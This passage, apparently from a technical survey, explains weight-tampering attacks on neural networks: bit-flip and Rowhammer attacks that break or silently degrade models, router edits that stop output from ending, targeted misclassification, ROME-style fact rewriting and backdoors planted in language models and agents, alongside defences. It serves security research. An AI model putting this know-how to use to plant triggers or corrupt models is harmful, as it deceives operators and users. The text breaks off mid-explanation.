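Suppose the 0.5 in the first example is the weight that connects one pixel to the "stop" score in the traffic-sign classifier. After the exponent flip, any photograph in which that pixel isn't black gets a "stop" score of around 10^38, so the classifier labels nearly every photograph a stop sign.

In a deep network, the huge value goes on to the next layer, where many units multiply it by their own weights and add it to their sums. Their outputs then depend almost entirely on the bad weight rather than the photograph. A layer or two later, values exceed the largest number the format can hold and become infinity. Subtracting infinity from infinity gives NaN, and any later sum that includes a NaN is also NaN.

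Smaller errors can also swamp the input, because most modern networks rescale each layer's values to a standard size. If one value in a list of 4,096 becomes 32,768 while the rest stay around 1, the list's root mean square is 512, so the network divides everything by 512. The bad value becomes 64 and each of the others about 0.002, which leaves the next layer with very little information about the input.

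A sign flip can do great harm early in a network, even though it creates no huge number. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv, 2026) gives the example of an edge detector, a small grid of weights that are positive on one side and negative on the other. The two sides cancel over a plain area of an image. If one large weight changes sign, they stop cancelling, and every later layer receives wrong information about where the edges are. In ShuffleNetV2, a small image classifier, flipping the sign of one large weight in the first ten layers removed 93.9 percent of the model's accuracy. The same edit in the last ten layers removed 0.01 percent.

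Most weights are far less important. In tests on 48 image classifiers, flipping the signs of as many as 100,000 randomly chosen weights had no consistent effect on accuracy in many of the models.

### Searching for the most damaging bits

Rakin, He and Fan introduced the standard way of finding these bits in 2019, with their Bit-Flip Attack on image classifiers. It is roughly training in reverse. Training computes a gradient g for each weight, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. If flipping a bit would change the weight by Δw, the loss should change by about

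ΔL ≈ g × Δw

The attacker ranks bits by this estimate, tries flipping the most promising ones, keeps the flip that raises the loss most, and repeats. The attacker has to test the flips because the estimate is accurate only for small changes, and flipping a high bit changes a parameter by a large amount. Galil and colleagues say the attack removes 99.7 percent of the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, but they report 11 flips in their discussion and five in their comparison table.

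This search requires some data and many runs of the model. Galil and colleagues sought a method that needs neither. At the end of training the gradient is close to zero, so the change in loss depends mainly on the loss's curvature h: ΔL ≈ ½h(Δw)². Flipping the sign of a weight w changes it by −2w, so the expected damage is 2hw². If curvature is similar across a layer, flipping the signs of the largest weights does the most damage. Two such flips in early layers removed 99.8 percent of ResNet-50's accuracy. An 8-bit version of the model took eight flips, or one when they refined the choice by running the model once on random input.

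Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025), in *SBFA*, looked for single bits that could break a language model when flipped. They scored each weight by multiplying its gradient by the largest change one bit flip could make while keeping the weight within its layer's normal range, then tested the 100 highest-scoring weights. The search took about 18 minutes on one data-centre GPU for a model with 14 billion parameters.

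The table gives results from both groups. The sign-flip tests used 50 mathematics questions. The single-bit tests used 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and their results are the best of three attempts.

| Model | Edit | Flips | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Signs | 2 | 78% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | Signs | 4 | 86% | 4% |
| Nemotron Nano 8B | Signs | 17 | 94% | 0% |
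| Qwen2.5-7B | Any bit, 16-bit weights | 1 | 71% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Any bit, 16-bit weights | 1 | 53% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | Any bit, 16-bit weights | 1 | 69% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Any bit, 16-bit weights | 1 | 70% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Any bit, 16-bit weights | 1 | 77% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Any bit, 16-bit weights | 1 | 68% | 0% |
| Gemma3-12B | Any bit, 16-bit weights | 1 | 72% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Any bit, 8-bit weights | 1 | 79% | 8% |
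| Gemma3-12B | Any bit, 8-bit weights | 5 | 64% | 4% |

A score of zero on an exam with four options per question probably means that the model has stopped giving recognisable answers, since guessing would get 25 percent. After its two sign flips, Qwen3-30B-A3B only repeated "I'm going to help you with the solution."

That model is a mixture of experts, meaning it contains many small networks (the experts) and a router that sends each token, a word or piece of a word, to only a few of them. The two flips were in two different experts, so they could directly affect only the tokens sent to those experts. But a language model builds each new word from its internal representations of the earlier ones, and Galil and colleagues think a few corrupted representations were enough to spoil everything that followed.

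An attacker who can flip the top exponent bit of a weight may not need to search for a vulnerable weight. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, flipping that bit in one randomly chosen weight in an early layer cut accuracy to 6 percent, whereas 27 random sign flips left it at 70 percent.

### Simulated flips and real ones

For every result in the table, the researchers changed the bits directly in software. An attacker who has to rely on memory faults usually uses Rowhammer, in which a program accesses one row of memory cells so rapidly that charge leaks from neighbouring rows and some of their bits flip.

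Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to do this on a separate graphics card, an Nvidia A6000. They produced eight bit flips across the four memory banks they attacked. A single flip lowered the accuracy of each of five image classifiers by between 56 and 80 percent. These figures are probably percentage points, because one of the classifiers, AlexNet, normally scores about 56 percent on the ImageNet test. That would mean the models lost almost all their accuracy. The attacker had to share the card with the victim, and the card's error-correcting memory was off.

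In 2026 the same laboratory reported about 114,000 bit flips per gigabyte on the A6000, compared with 16 for the earlier attack (Lin, Qu and colleagues, *GPUThor*).

A model with 8 billion 16-bit parameters takes up 16 gigabytes. By a rough calculation, about 256 of its bits would lie on cells that can flip at the 2025 rate, and about 16 of these would be top exponent bits. Some cells flip only from 1 to 0, which is the wrong direction, but an attacker who just wants to break the model might need only one that flips from 0 to 1. An attacker who needs one particular bit has much worse odds. The chance that it lies on a flippable cell was about one in 500 million at the 2025 rate and is about one in 75,000 at the new one, unless the attacker can influence where the model sits in memory, as *GPUHammer*'s threat model allows. Even so, attacks that need dozens of chosen bits are still far beyond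 anything shown on a real card.

Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores extra check bits with the data. On these cards, it can correct one flipped bit in each 16-byte block and detect two, so it stopped the earlier GPU attacks. Owners don't always use it, because it takes up memory and can slow the card. *GPUBreach* (2026) reports that two cloud providers rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default.

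ECC no longer stops every attack. With it on, the *GPUThor* attack caused an average of one uncorrectable error an hour on an A6000. Each error made the card unusable until someone reset it, which can take up to 20 minutes in the cloud. Three flips in one block are rarer but worse, because ECC can miscorrect them and pass on corrupted data without warning. The researchers also used multi-bit errors to gain control of the system with ECC on. They did not try to lower a model's accuracy this way, but an attacker with that much control could presumably rewrite the weights directly, without depending on which bits happen to flip.

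All these results are for workstation cards with GDDR6 memory. Data-centre cards that run large models, such as the A100 and H100, use a different type of memory, HBM, so these flip rates don't apply to them.

Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, make a much bolder claim. They say an attacker who gains remote access to the victim's computer and runs a program on it can flip a chosen bit of a language model in 31.7 seconds, with complete reliability, and cut its accuracy from 73.5 percent to zero. But they also mention units of 500 bit flips when describing their tests, which is hard to reconcile with a single-bit attack. Some of the flips were in the model file's header, and the model then scored zero on every task, as one would expect if the file no longer loaded. *GPUHammer* is better evidence of what real hardware allows.

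### Making a model worse without making it babble

Operators would soon withdraw a model that produced gibberish, so Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SilentStriker*, tried to make language models give wrong answers in readable English. Raising the usual loss also makes the text less fluent, so they used an objective with two parts. One penalises the words that carry the content of the correct answer, such as "Everest" and "Himalayas" for a question about the tallest mountain. The other keeps the output fluent by penalising perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to the model.

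In simulation, 50 bit flips in an 8-bit Llama-3.1-8B cut its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 65.7 to 7.6 percent. GPT-4o, another language model, rated the naturalness of the answers at 63.0 out of 100, down from 66.0. An earlier attack, GenBFA, reduced both accuracy and naturalness to zero. Xu and colleagues argue that the wrong answers look like ordinary hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce even without tampering.

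Some of the damaged model's wrong answers look like normal mistakes. Asked for the tallest mountain in the world, it named Mauna Kea in Hawaii. But when asked for the boiling point of water, it replied that it was "hoping for something like 0.7C or 1.2C", which few people would take for a normal mistake. The rating doesn't reflect this difference because GPT-4o was told to be lenient and to ignore facts, logic and coherence. Its instructions reserved scores of 60 to 80 for text that might have clear errors or even be meaningless, so a score of 63 is weak evidence of quality.

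Perplexity on ordinary Wikipedia text also tripled, from 19.5 to 60.4. An owner who regularly ran a few dozen questions with known answers would notice the fall in accuracy straight away. The attack is hard to notice only for users who can't check the answers and owners who don't test a model once it is running.

### Output that doesn't stop

An attacker may also want to waste the victim's money. A language model ends its answer by producing a special stop token, and in mixture-of-experts models a few experts are unusually active when the model produces it. In *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack*, Lin, Zheng and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in the router to steer tokens away from those experts. The model then tends to keep writing until it reaches its length limit. Customers who pay by the token are charged for the extra text, and the provider's hardware is tied up generating it.

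The attacker's best result was on Mixtral, a model with eight experts per layer. Changing three bits for each of two experts tripled the length of its answers on a news-sorting task, while accuracy stayed at 84 percent. But on a summarising task, the same six changes made the output only 1 percent longer and ruined the summaries, whose overlap with reference versions fell from 0.36 to 0.10.

After 18 flips, DeepSeek-V2-Lite's answers on the news task became about 385 times as long. The ratio overstates the problem because the normal answer was only two or three tokens and the limit was 1,024. Accuracy also fell, from 81 to 38 percent on this task and from 92 to 2 percent on a sentiment test, so the claim that the attack largely preserves quality holds only for some models and tasks. These flips were also simulated.

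A cap on output length limits the cost of each request but doesn't repair the model. Software that detects loops can stop an answer early, though it will sometimes cut off text that is repetitive for good reason. A provider that tracks average answer length should notice a threefold rise, but may well attribute it to a software update or a change in what customers are asking.

### What a saboteur gains

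An attacker who can already write to the model file gains little by flipping a few bits instead of deleting it. The owner restores a backup in either case, and a file hash (a short fingerprint of the contents) exposes a one-bit edit as reliably as a full replacement. If the attacker wants the damage to go unnoticed, he can swap in a slightly worse version of the same model. Using as few flips as possible is mainly useful to attackers who can't reach the file and have to rely on memory faults.

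Changing a model's parameters in memory helps attackers mainly by making the fault hard to diagnose. Restarting the service loads a clean copy from disk, so the problem disappears before anyone has explained it. If attackers delete the model file instead, the copy in memory usually keeps working until the next restart, and then the cause of the failure is obvious.

Many of the failures are obvious, such as NaN errors, endless boilerplate or a classifier that gives everything the same label, but people may not realise that someone caused them. Uncorrectable memory errors are especially misleading. After nine in one bank, or 512 across the card, the card reports itself as defective and eligible for return, so the owner may replace it without suspecting the other customer who was sharing it. The card also counts the single-bit errors that ECC corrects, and a sudden rise in that count during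 one customer's sessions would be a reason to investigate.

### Checking weights in memory

A value-range check compares each weight with the smallest and largest values normally found in its layer. It catches a weight of 1.7 × 10^38, and it should catch most of the top-exponent flips that *GPUHammer* used on a real card. It can't catch a change from 0.5 to −0.5 in a layer whose weights run from −1 to 1. Guo and colleagues chose flips that stayed within the normal range, and a single one broke every 16-bit model they tried. The check is even weaker for 8-bit weights, because quantisation usually scales each group of weights to fill the available range, which makes −125 an ordinary value.

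With a runtime checksum, the owner computes a short number from each block of weights when the model loads, then recomputes it at intervals. Any single flip changes the number, even if the new weight looks plausible. Xu and colleagues dismiss such checks as "prohibitively expensive" for billions of parameters, but they don't measure the overhead, and the claim looks doubtful. An 8-bit model with 8 billion parameters takes up 8 gigabytes, which an A6000 can read in about a hundredth of a second. Reading it once a minute would take about 0.02 percent of the A6000's time. Computing the checksums would add some time, and a phone would be perhaps ten times slower, but neither seems prohibitive. The larger weaknesses are that the model can give bad answers between checks and that an attacker who controls the whole system can interfere with the checking program.

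Another option is to protect only the most sensitive weights, with extra copies or stronger error correction. Galil and colleagues found that guarding 1 percent of parameters stopped or nearly stopped the Bit-Flip Attack on three of the four models they tried. MobileNet-V2 still lost 44.3 percent of its accuracy, although they say the defence "nullifies" the attack on every model. Guo and colleagues found a similar problem in Llama-3.1-8B. When they excluded the component with the most dangerous bits from their search, they found 18 more such bits elsewhere, each enough to break the model by itself.

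## Changing the answer for a chosen input or class

An attacker can ruin a model by changing a single bit, but it is harder to make the model misread one stop sign without changing any of its other answers. The model uses the same parameters for every photograph, so an edit that changes the answer for one also shifts the scores of others.

### The smallest edit that works

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Fault Sneaking Attack*, treated this as an optimisation problem. The attacker picks some inputs and a wrong answer for each. He also collects a protected set, which is a sample of ordinary inputs whose answers should stay as they are. If θ is the list of the model's parameters and δ is the list of changes to them, he looks for the δ that minimises

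D(δ) + Σ_i c_i · max( max_{j≠y_i} s_j(x_i; θ+δ) − s_{y_i}(x_i; θ+δ), 0 )

Here y_i is the answer the attacker wants for input x_i: the wrong answer for a chosen input and the correct one for a protected input. The score for class *j* is s_j. Each term in the sum is zero if the wanted class has the highest score, and otherwise it measures how far that class's score is below the highest. The constants c_i set how much each input matters, and D(δ) measures the edit.

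D can count the changed parameters (the ℓ0 norm) or measure the total size of the changes, the square root of the sum of their squares (the ℓ2 norm). An attacker who relies on memory faults cares about the count, because every changed parameter needs at least one bit flip. An attacker who can overwrite the model file can ignore the count but wants a small total size, because large changes tend to alter the model's answers on more of the other inputs.

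Minimising the number of parameters changed usually makes the total size of the changes larger, and vice versa. Zhao and colleagues edited the 2,010-parameter last layer of a digit classifier to change its answer for one chosen image while keeping its answers for nine others. When they minimised the number of parameters changed, the edit altered 1,026 parameters and had a total size of 863. When they minimised the size, it altered 1,431 parameters and had a total size of 393.

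These searches don't always find the true minimum. When the attack targeted one image and didn't have to preserve the answers for any others, the search for the fewest changes altered 222 parameters in the last layer. A second run, restricted to that layer's biases, got the same result by changing only two.

### A last-layer example

The last layer of a deep classifier works like the whole ten-sign classifier, except that its input is a list of features h that the earlier layers compute from the photograph. The score for class *k* is w_k · h + b_k.

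Suppose that on the attacker's chosen photograph "stop" leads "speed limit" by 4.0. He needs to close that gap, so he decides to raise the "speed limit" score by 4.2. The smallest change to the "speed limit" weights, measured by total size, runs along the photograph's own feature vector h*:

δ = 4.2 h* / |h*|²

On any other photograph, with features h, the same edit raises the "speed limit" score by

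δ · h = 4.2 × (|h| / |h*|) × cos(h, h*)

The last factor is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. If a photograph has an equally long feature vector with a cosine similarity of 0.1, its "speed limit" score rises by 0.42.

The model's answer for a photograph changes to "speed limit" if this rise is larger than the current answer's lead over "speed limit". The table gives invented examples, all with feature vectors of equal length.

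| Photograph | Cosine similarity | Rise in "speed limit" | Lead before the edit | Answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chosen stop sign | 1.00 | 4.20 | 4.0 | Speed limit |
| The same sign a moment later | 0.95 | 3.99 | 3.8 | Speed limit |
| A different stop sign | 0.80 | 3.36 | 5.0 | Stop |
| A blurred yield sign | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.3 | Speed limit |
| A clear yield sign | 0.10 | 0.42 | 6.0 | Yield |

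Similar photographs are affected most because they get nearly the full rise. Unrelated ones flip only if the model was already close to answering "speed limit". Doubling the length of the feature vector also doubles the rise. In many networks the features are never negative, so the cosine can't be negative either, and the edit pushes almost every photograph at least slightly towards "speed limit".

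The attacker can protect a photograph by removing the part of δ that runs along its feature vector, but must then lengthen what remains to get the full 4.2 on the chosen photograph. If the two photographs' feature vectors have cosine similarity c, the edit grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − c²). The edit is half a percent larger for c = 0.1 but 2.3 times as large for c = 0.9, and a larger edit has more effect on unprotected photographs.

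In the same layer, changing fewer weights can affect other photographs more. Suppose h* consists of 100 features, each equal to 0.1. The edit above changes 100 weights by 0.42 each, for a rise of 4.2. The attacker could get the same rise by changing just one weight by 42, but then any photograph in which that feature is 0.3 gets a rise of 12.6.

### Disabling a class

Abuadbba and colleagues tried a cruder edit on a ResNet-18 trained on traffic signs. They set the 512 last-layer weights that feed the "Stop" class to zero, which changed roughly 0.005 percent of the model's about 11 million parameters.

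After the edit, the "Stop" score is the same for every photograph. It equals the bias, or zero if the edit also removes the bias (the description mentions only the weights, but the table's caption includes biases). The model then labels a stop sign as whichever other class scores highest. The attacker has disabled the class without choosing the wrong answer, which may be a speed limit for one photograph and a yield sign for another. "Stop" could still win if every other score falls below its fixed value.

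Abuadbba and colleagues say that the edited model misclassified stop signs, but their table doesn't include its accuracy after the edit. If the test set has 270 stop signs among 12,630 images, as assumed earlier, misclassifying every stop sign would lower overall accuracy by about 2.1 percentage points. Checking the accuracy for each class would immediately reveal the edit. Inspecting the last layer would also reveal it, because 512 weights together would be exactly zero, and trained weights hardly ever are.

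### From one bias to a handful of bits

Liu, Wei and colleagues (2017) introduced the first edits that let an attacker choose the wrong answer, in *Fault injection attack on deep neural network*. Their single-bias attack changes one bias to push the chosen image into another class. A bias doesn't depend on the features, so in the last-layer example every photograph would get the full rise of 4.2, however little it resembled the chosen one. Their other attack uses gradient descent to change many weights, then repeatedly undoes the smallest change and checks that the edit still works. Zhao and colleagues report that redirecting one image this way lowers accuracy by 3.86 points on handwritten digits (MNIST) and 2.35 points on small photographs (CIFAR-10), in the best case.

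Fault Sneaking, their own method, lowered these costs to 0.8 and 1.0 points. It needed a large protected set to do so, as the accuracy figures show:

| Chosen and protected images together | MNIST, 1 chosen | MNIST, 16 chosen | CIFAR-10, 1 chosen | CIFAR-10, 16 chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 85.2% | 29.7% | 57.7% | 18.3% |
| 200 | 96.7% | 92.6% | 72.3% | 35.4% |
| 1,000 | 98.7% | 96.9% | 78.5% | 76.4% |
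| No edit | 99.5% | 99.5% | 79.5% | 79.5% |

With 49 protected images, redirecting a single image lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points on MNIST and 21.8 on CIFAR-10, far more than the older attack did. Much of the improvement therefore comes from having 999 correctly labelled images to protect. Even in the best MNIST result, redirecting one image causes about 80 new errors in 10,000 test images.

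Bai, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits*, applied the idea to quantised models, whose weights can take only certain values. They treated each stored bit as a variable, capped the number of flips, and edited only the last-layer weights of the correct class and the intended wrong one. They ran 1,000 attacks on an 8-bit ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, and every attack made the model give the intended wrong answer for the chosen image. The attacks took 7.37 flips on average, and accuracy on other images fell from 69.50 to 69.41 percent. Fine-tuning the last layer instead also worked every time, but it changed about 277,000 bits and cut accuracy to 59.33 percent.

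A loss of 0.09 points on ImageNet's validation set of 50,000 images is about 45 new errors per attack. Each class has only 50 images in that set, so an edit that made the model misclassify the chosen image's whole class would produce about the same loss. Overall accuracy on ImageNet therefore can't show whether an edit affected little beyond the chosen image.

On CIFAR-10, the attack needed only 5.57 bit flips on average against an 8-bit ResNet, but it lowered accuracy from 92.16 to 88.20 percent, or about 390 new errors for each chosen image. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so an edit to the weights of two classes directly involves a fifth of its images, compared with 0.2 percent of ImageNet's.

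Spillover onto similar images helps an attacker who wants a whole class misclassified. Images of one class tend to have similar features, so an edit along their average feature vector shifts the model's output for most of them in the same way. Bai and colleagues describe an earlier bit-flip attack, T-BFA, that makes the model assign every image of one class, or of all classes, to a target class. *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits* (2022) extended the single-image method to inputs that carry a trigger.

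### False answers from a language model

A language model's last layer is also a classifier, which gives each token in the model's vocabulary a score. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026), in *TFL*, used this to make language models give false answers to two questions, one about the first US president and one about the world's highest mountain. The same group also broke language models with single bit flips.

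Their search picks one bit at a time. It first ranks bits by how much flipping them should raise the probability of the false answer, and keeps the best 100. It then tries each of these and penalises any that lowers the model's score on general exam questions or raises its error on Wikipedia text. The search repeats these steps until the model gives the false answers or 50 bits have been flipped. When restricted to the last layer, it needed 3 or 4 flips for Qwen3-8B, 7 for a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and 13 or 14 for Llama-3.1-8B. Each flip took six to seven minutes to find. Protecting the last layer didn't stop the attack on Qwen3-8B, which then needed 5 to 17 flips elsewhere in the model.

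The choice of false answer made a large difference. These are the results for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K (school mathematics) and TriviaQA (general knowledge):

| False answer | Flips | GSM8K | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| William Henry Harrison | 1 | 84% | 49% |
| "Sakiko" | 8 | 68% | 33% |
| Mount Chimborazo | 3 | 83% | 62% |
| "Mount Anon" | 14 | 61% | 36% |
| Harrison and Chimborazo | 4 | 81% | 48% |
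| "Sakiko" and "Mount Anon" | 32 | 60% | 32% |

Harrison was the ninth president, while Sakiko is a Japanese given name unrelated to the question. Changing the answer to Sakiko takes a larger edit, which disturbs more of the model's other answers, because Sakiko starts with a lower score in the last layer. When Llama-3.1-8B is about to name the first president, "George" scores 26.4, "John" (as in John Adams) scores 17.4, and the first token of "Sakiko" scores only 10.25. An edit therefore has to close a gap of 9 points for Adams but 16 for Sakiko.

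Guo and colleagues don't give scores for the unmodified models, so it is hard to tell how precise even the plausible edits are. In their table, the Chimborazo edit left the TriviaQA score at 62 percent. Unless that edit improved the model, the original scored at least 62, and the single flip for Harrison lowered the score by 13 points or more. Part of this drop could be chance, since the whole-number percentages suggest tests of only about 100 questions. It may also be a real side effect, because many trivia answers are names and a change that favours "William" in the last layer applies to every question.

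The edited Llama-3.1-8B scored between 65 and 75 percent on GSM8K. Xu and colleagues measured 65.7 percent for an unmodified 8-bit copy in their SilentStriker tests. The two groups may have set up the test differently, so this is only rough evidence that the edit preserved the model's mathematical ability.

Two questions are also a very small sample. Guo and colleagues don't report whether the false answers persist when the questions are reworded, or how many answers to related questions also change. They looked for flippable bits on real hardware, but the main test computer had 8 gigabytes of memory, too little to hold even the smaller models in 8-bit form alongside an operating system.

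### Rewriting a fact

An attacker who has the model file doesn't need to limit how many bits they change, and can use methods researchers developed for correcting a model's facts. The best known is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues published in 2022. Trodet (2025), in *LLM Poisoning [1/3]*, explains it from an attacker's point of view.

The first step in ROME is to find where the model recalls a fact. Given the words "The Space Needle is in downtown", a language model should continue with "Seattle". The researcher runs this prompt once normally and once with random noise added to the representation of "The Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" unlikely. The researcher then repeats the noisy run many times, each time restoring the internal state at one layer and one token from the normal run. If restoring a state makes "Seattle" likely again, that state matters for recalling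 the fact. In GPT-2-XL, the states that mattered included an early site in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject, and Trodet found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B.

The important part at that site is the feed-forward block, which consists mainly of two matrices. The first compares the current token's representation with thousands of learned patterns and, after a non-linear step, produces a list of activations k, the "key". The second matrix, W, turns this into a vector v = Wk, the "value", which the block adds to the representation. ROME finds a value v* that makes the model give the new answer and changes W so that the subject's key k* produces it. The simplest change that does this is

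W′ = W + (v* − Wk*) k*ᵀ / (k* · k*)

The edit changes the value for any other key k by (v* − Wk*) multiplied by (k · k*)/(k* · k*). As in the traffic-sign example, an equally long key with cosine similarity 0.1 to k* gets a tenth of the change. ROME improves on this simple version by using statistics from ordinary text to reduce the edit's effect on common keys.

Trodet calls the result "a single weight tweak", which is misleading because the edit can change every number in the matrix W. In Llama-3.1-8B, W has 4,096 rows and 14,336 columns, so it holds about 59 million numbers, or 0.7 percent of the model. TFL changed the same kind of answer by flipping one bit.

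Mithril Security used ROME to edit one falsehood into GPT-J-6B, that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon. The altered model is known as PoisonGPT. Such an edit is tied to the key for one subject, so a question about another subject, such as what Neil Armstrong is famous for, may still get a true answer. A user who saw both answers could notice the contradiction but might take it for an ordinary hallucination.

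### How many inputs one edit can serve

Each extra chosen input requires the same parameters to produce another change. Zhao and colleagues found that when they chose fewer than ten images, nearly all changed as intended. When they chose more, the edit usually succeeded on only about ten. The accuracy of 96.9 percent for 16 chosen digits therefore looks somewhat better than it should, because several of those 16 probably kept their correct answers.

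They describe ten as the model's tolerance for hidden faults. That number may depend more on the set-up than on the model, since they edited only the last layer and their search is imperfect.

In *Server-Based Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2018), Liao, Zhong and colleagues measured how much accuracy a model loses when it is edited without a protected set. Their edit changes the weights by gradient descent and penalises large changes, but does nothing to preserve particular answers. Letting one chosen spam email through a single-layer spam filter reduced its accuracy by 0.68 points, and letting five through reduced it by nearly 45. About half of the emails were spam, so a filter that let everything through would lose roughly as much. A convolutional network for handwritten digits lost less accuracy, with an average drop of 0.35 points for one chosen image and a drop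 of between 8 and 13 points for five images sent to the same wrong digit.

Liao and colleagues also tried to get the same result by mislabelling between one and five chosen examples before training. In 100 trials for each number of examples, the convolutional network never gave the wrong answer to all of them. The spam filter gave the wrong answer in 5 percent of trials with a single mislabelled example. Thousands of correctly labelled examples outweigh one wrong label, so an attacker who wants one particular input misread does much better by editing the weights.

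Larger models can hold many more edits. According to Trodet, MEMIT, a successor to ROME, can change thousands of facts at once by solving for the weight updates together. AlphaEdit, from 2024, removes from each update any part that would affect a set of protected facts, much as the traffic-sign attacker removes the part of an update that lies along a protected photograph. It guarantees protection only for the facts in that set.

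### Why a random test misses the chosen input

If one question in a million involves an edited fact, a test of 10,000 random questions has about a 1 percent chance of including such a question, and one wrong answer would lower accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. A test set is even less likely to include a single photograph from a particular camera.

Testing on random inputs can only catch the side effects. The 4-point loss on CIFAR-10 is about 15 times the sampling error of a test with 10,000 images, so an owner who knew the original accuracy would easily notice it. The 0.09-point loss on ImageNet is less than half the sampling error, even with 50,000 images, so the owner couldn't distinguish it from chance variation in a fresh sample.

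A tester who can guess what an attacker would want is more likely to find the tampering, because the damage is greatest on inputs similar to the one the attacker chose. For example, a few hundred extra photographs of stop signs, taken at different distances and in different light, are more likely to reveal a problem than another 10,000 random photographs. With a language model, the tester can ask about the same sensitive fact in many ways and from different starting points.

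## Hidden behaviour that waits for a trigger

A backdoor has to work on any input that contains the trigger, including inputs the attacker has never seen, whereas an edit for one chosen photograph only has to work on that photograph.

### What the attacker optimises

Let T(x) be the input x with the trigger added, y* the output the attacker wants, and θ₀ the model's original parameters. The attacker looks for new parameters θ that minimise

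E_x[ −log p_θ(y* | T(x)) ] + λ · E_x[ KL( p_θ₀(· | x) ‖ p_θ(· | x) ) ]

E_x is the average over the attacker's sample of inputs. The first term is the cross-entropy loss on triggered inputs, with y* as the label. The second is the shift in output probabilities on ordinary inputs (the Kullback–Leibler divergence again), and the constant λ sets its weight. The penalty covers only the ordinary inputs in the sample, so the planted behaviour may still appear without the trigger on other kinds of input.

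The single-layer sign classifier can't hold a good backdoor. Suppose pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, and the trigger is a white 4-by-4-pixel patch in the bottom right corner. The attacker raises the 16 "speed limit" weights for those pixels by 1.25 each and lowers the bias by 10. A white patch adds 20 − 10 = 10 to the "speed limit" score, and a mid-grey corner adds nothing. But a black corner subtracts 10, so the classifier starts to miss real speed-limit signs photographed against dark backgrounds.

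One extra neuron solves the problem by adding up the 16 pixels, subtracting 14, and outputting zero if the result is negative. The patch produces an output of 2, and a connecting weight of 5 then raises the "speed limit" score by 10. A grey or black corner produces zero. The neuron still activates if an ordinary photograph has a bleached-out sky in that corner, so a good trigger rarely appears in ordinary inputs.

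### Planting a backdoor through training data

In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced the method of planting hidden behaviour through retraining. The attacker adds the trigger to some of the training pictures and gives them all the label he wants. Ordinary training then teaches the model to link the trigger to that label.

This takes far fewer wrong labels than random flipping, because the correctly labelled stop signs don't contain the patch and so do little to counteract the wrong labels. The attacker has mislabelled every photograph that does contain the patch, even if those photographs make up only a small part of the data.

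*Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (2018) removed the need for the original training data. As Zeng and colleagues summarise it, the attacker synthesises a trigger that excites chosen neurons in a trained model, then retrains those neurons to respond to it. The drawback is that the attacker can't choose what the trigger looks like, because its appearance is computed from the model. FLIP, the label-only attack described earlier, later showed that the trigger needn't appear in the victim's training data.

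In *A small number of samples can poison LLMs of any size* (2025), Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents were enough to make language models produce gibberish after a marker phrase. Each document contained the phrase followed by gibberish. The same number worked for every size of model tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. For the largest model, the planted documents made up about 0.00016 percent of the training text. These results suggest that an attacker does not need to control a fixed percentage of the training text, a requirement that would make large models very hard to poison.

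The likely reason is the same as for the patch. Clean documents don't contain the phrase, so adding more does little to counteract the poisoned ones. The title is broader than the experiment supports, since 13 billion parameters is small by current standards. Gibberish is also easy to teach, and a backdoor that makes a model write subtly flawed code might need more poisoned documents.

### Building a backdoor by hand

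Hong, Carlini and Kurakin showed in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) that an attacker can plant a backdoor without retraining. Their method works like the extra neuron in the sign classifier, except that the attacker takes over neurons the model already has.

The attacker first finds neurons the model can do without by silencing them one at a time and checking accuracy on about 100 samples. From these he picks the neurons that respond most differently to inputs with and without the trigger. He then increases their incoming weights until the two sets of responses hardly overlap, and adjusts their biases so that ordinary inputs produce roughly zero. Finally, he uses large weights to connect these neurons to the class he wants the model to output. In image networks, he can also replace a few small filters in the early layers with copies of the trigger pattern, which respond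 strongly wherever that pattern appears.

The resulting backdoors worked on at least 96 percent of images containing the trigger and lowered accuracy on clean images by up to about three percentage points. Hong and colleagues used between 50 and 250 samples per model. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 100 percent of the time with 50 samples, while poisoning needed at least 1,000 to do about as well. The attack took a few minutes on the simpler networks and an hour on a large face-recognition model.

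The 96 percent figure is somewhat selective. It leaves out combinations where the trigger didn't suit the data or where neither poisoning nor editing worked, and ResNet-18 and the face model have results for only one of the four trigger designs. On these two models, and on CIFAR-10 generally, the attacker also had to adjust the trigger to suit the network, much as in the 2018 trojaning attack. Patches in the corners had no effect on the face model because its training photographs had no faces there.

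### Reusing dormant neurons

Lazarus, the neuron-editing technique from Zeng and colleagues, applies the idea to AI agents. The planted behaviour is a whole command, which the agent's software may execute. The researchers credit Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with finding the central insight in February 2026.

The edit goes into the last feed-forward block of a language model. If h is the current token's representation, each neuron there computes an activation

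a = silu(g · h) × (u · h), where silu(z) = z / (1 + e^−z)

and adds a × d to the representation. The neuron's parameters are the three lists g, u and d. The silu function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero.

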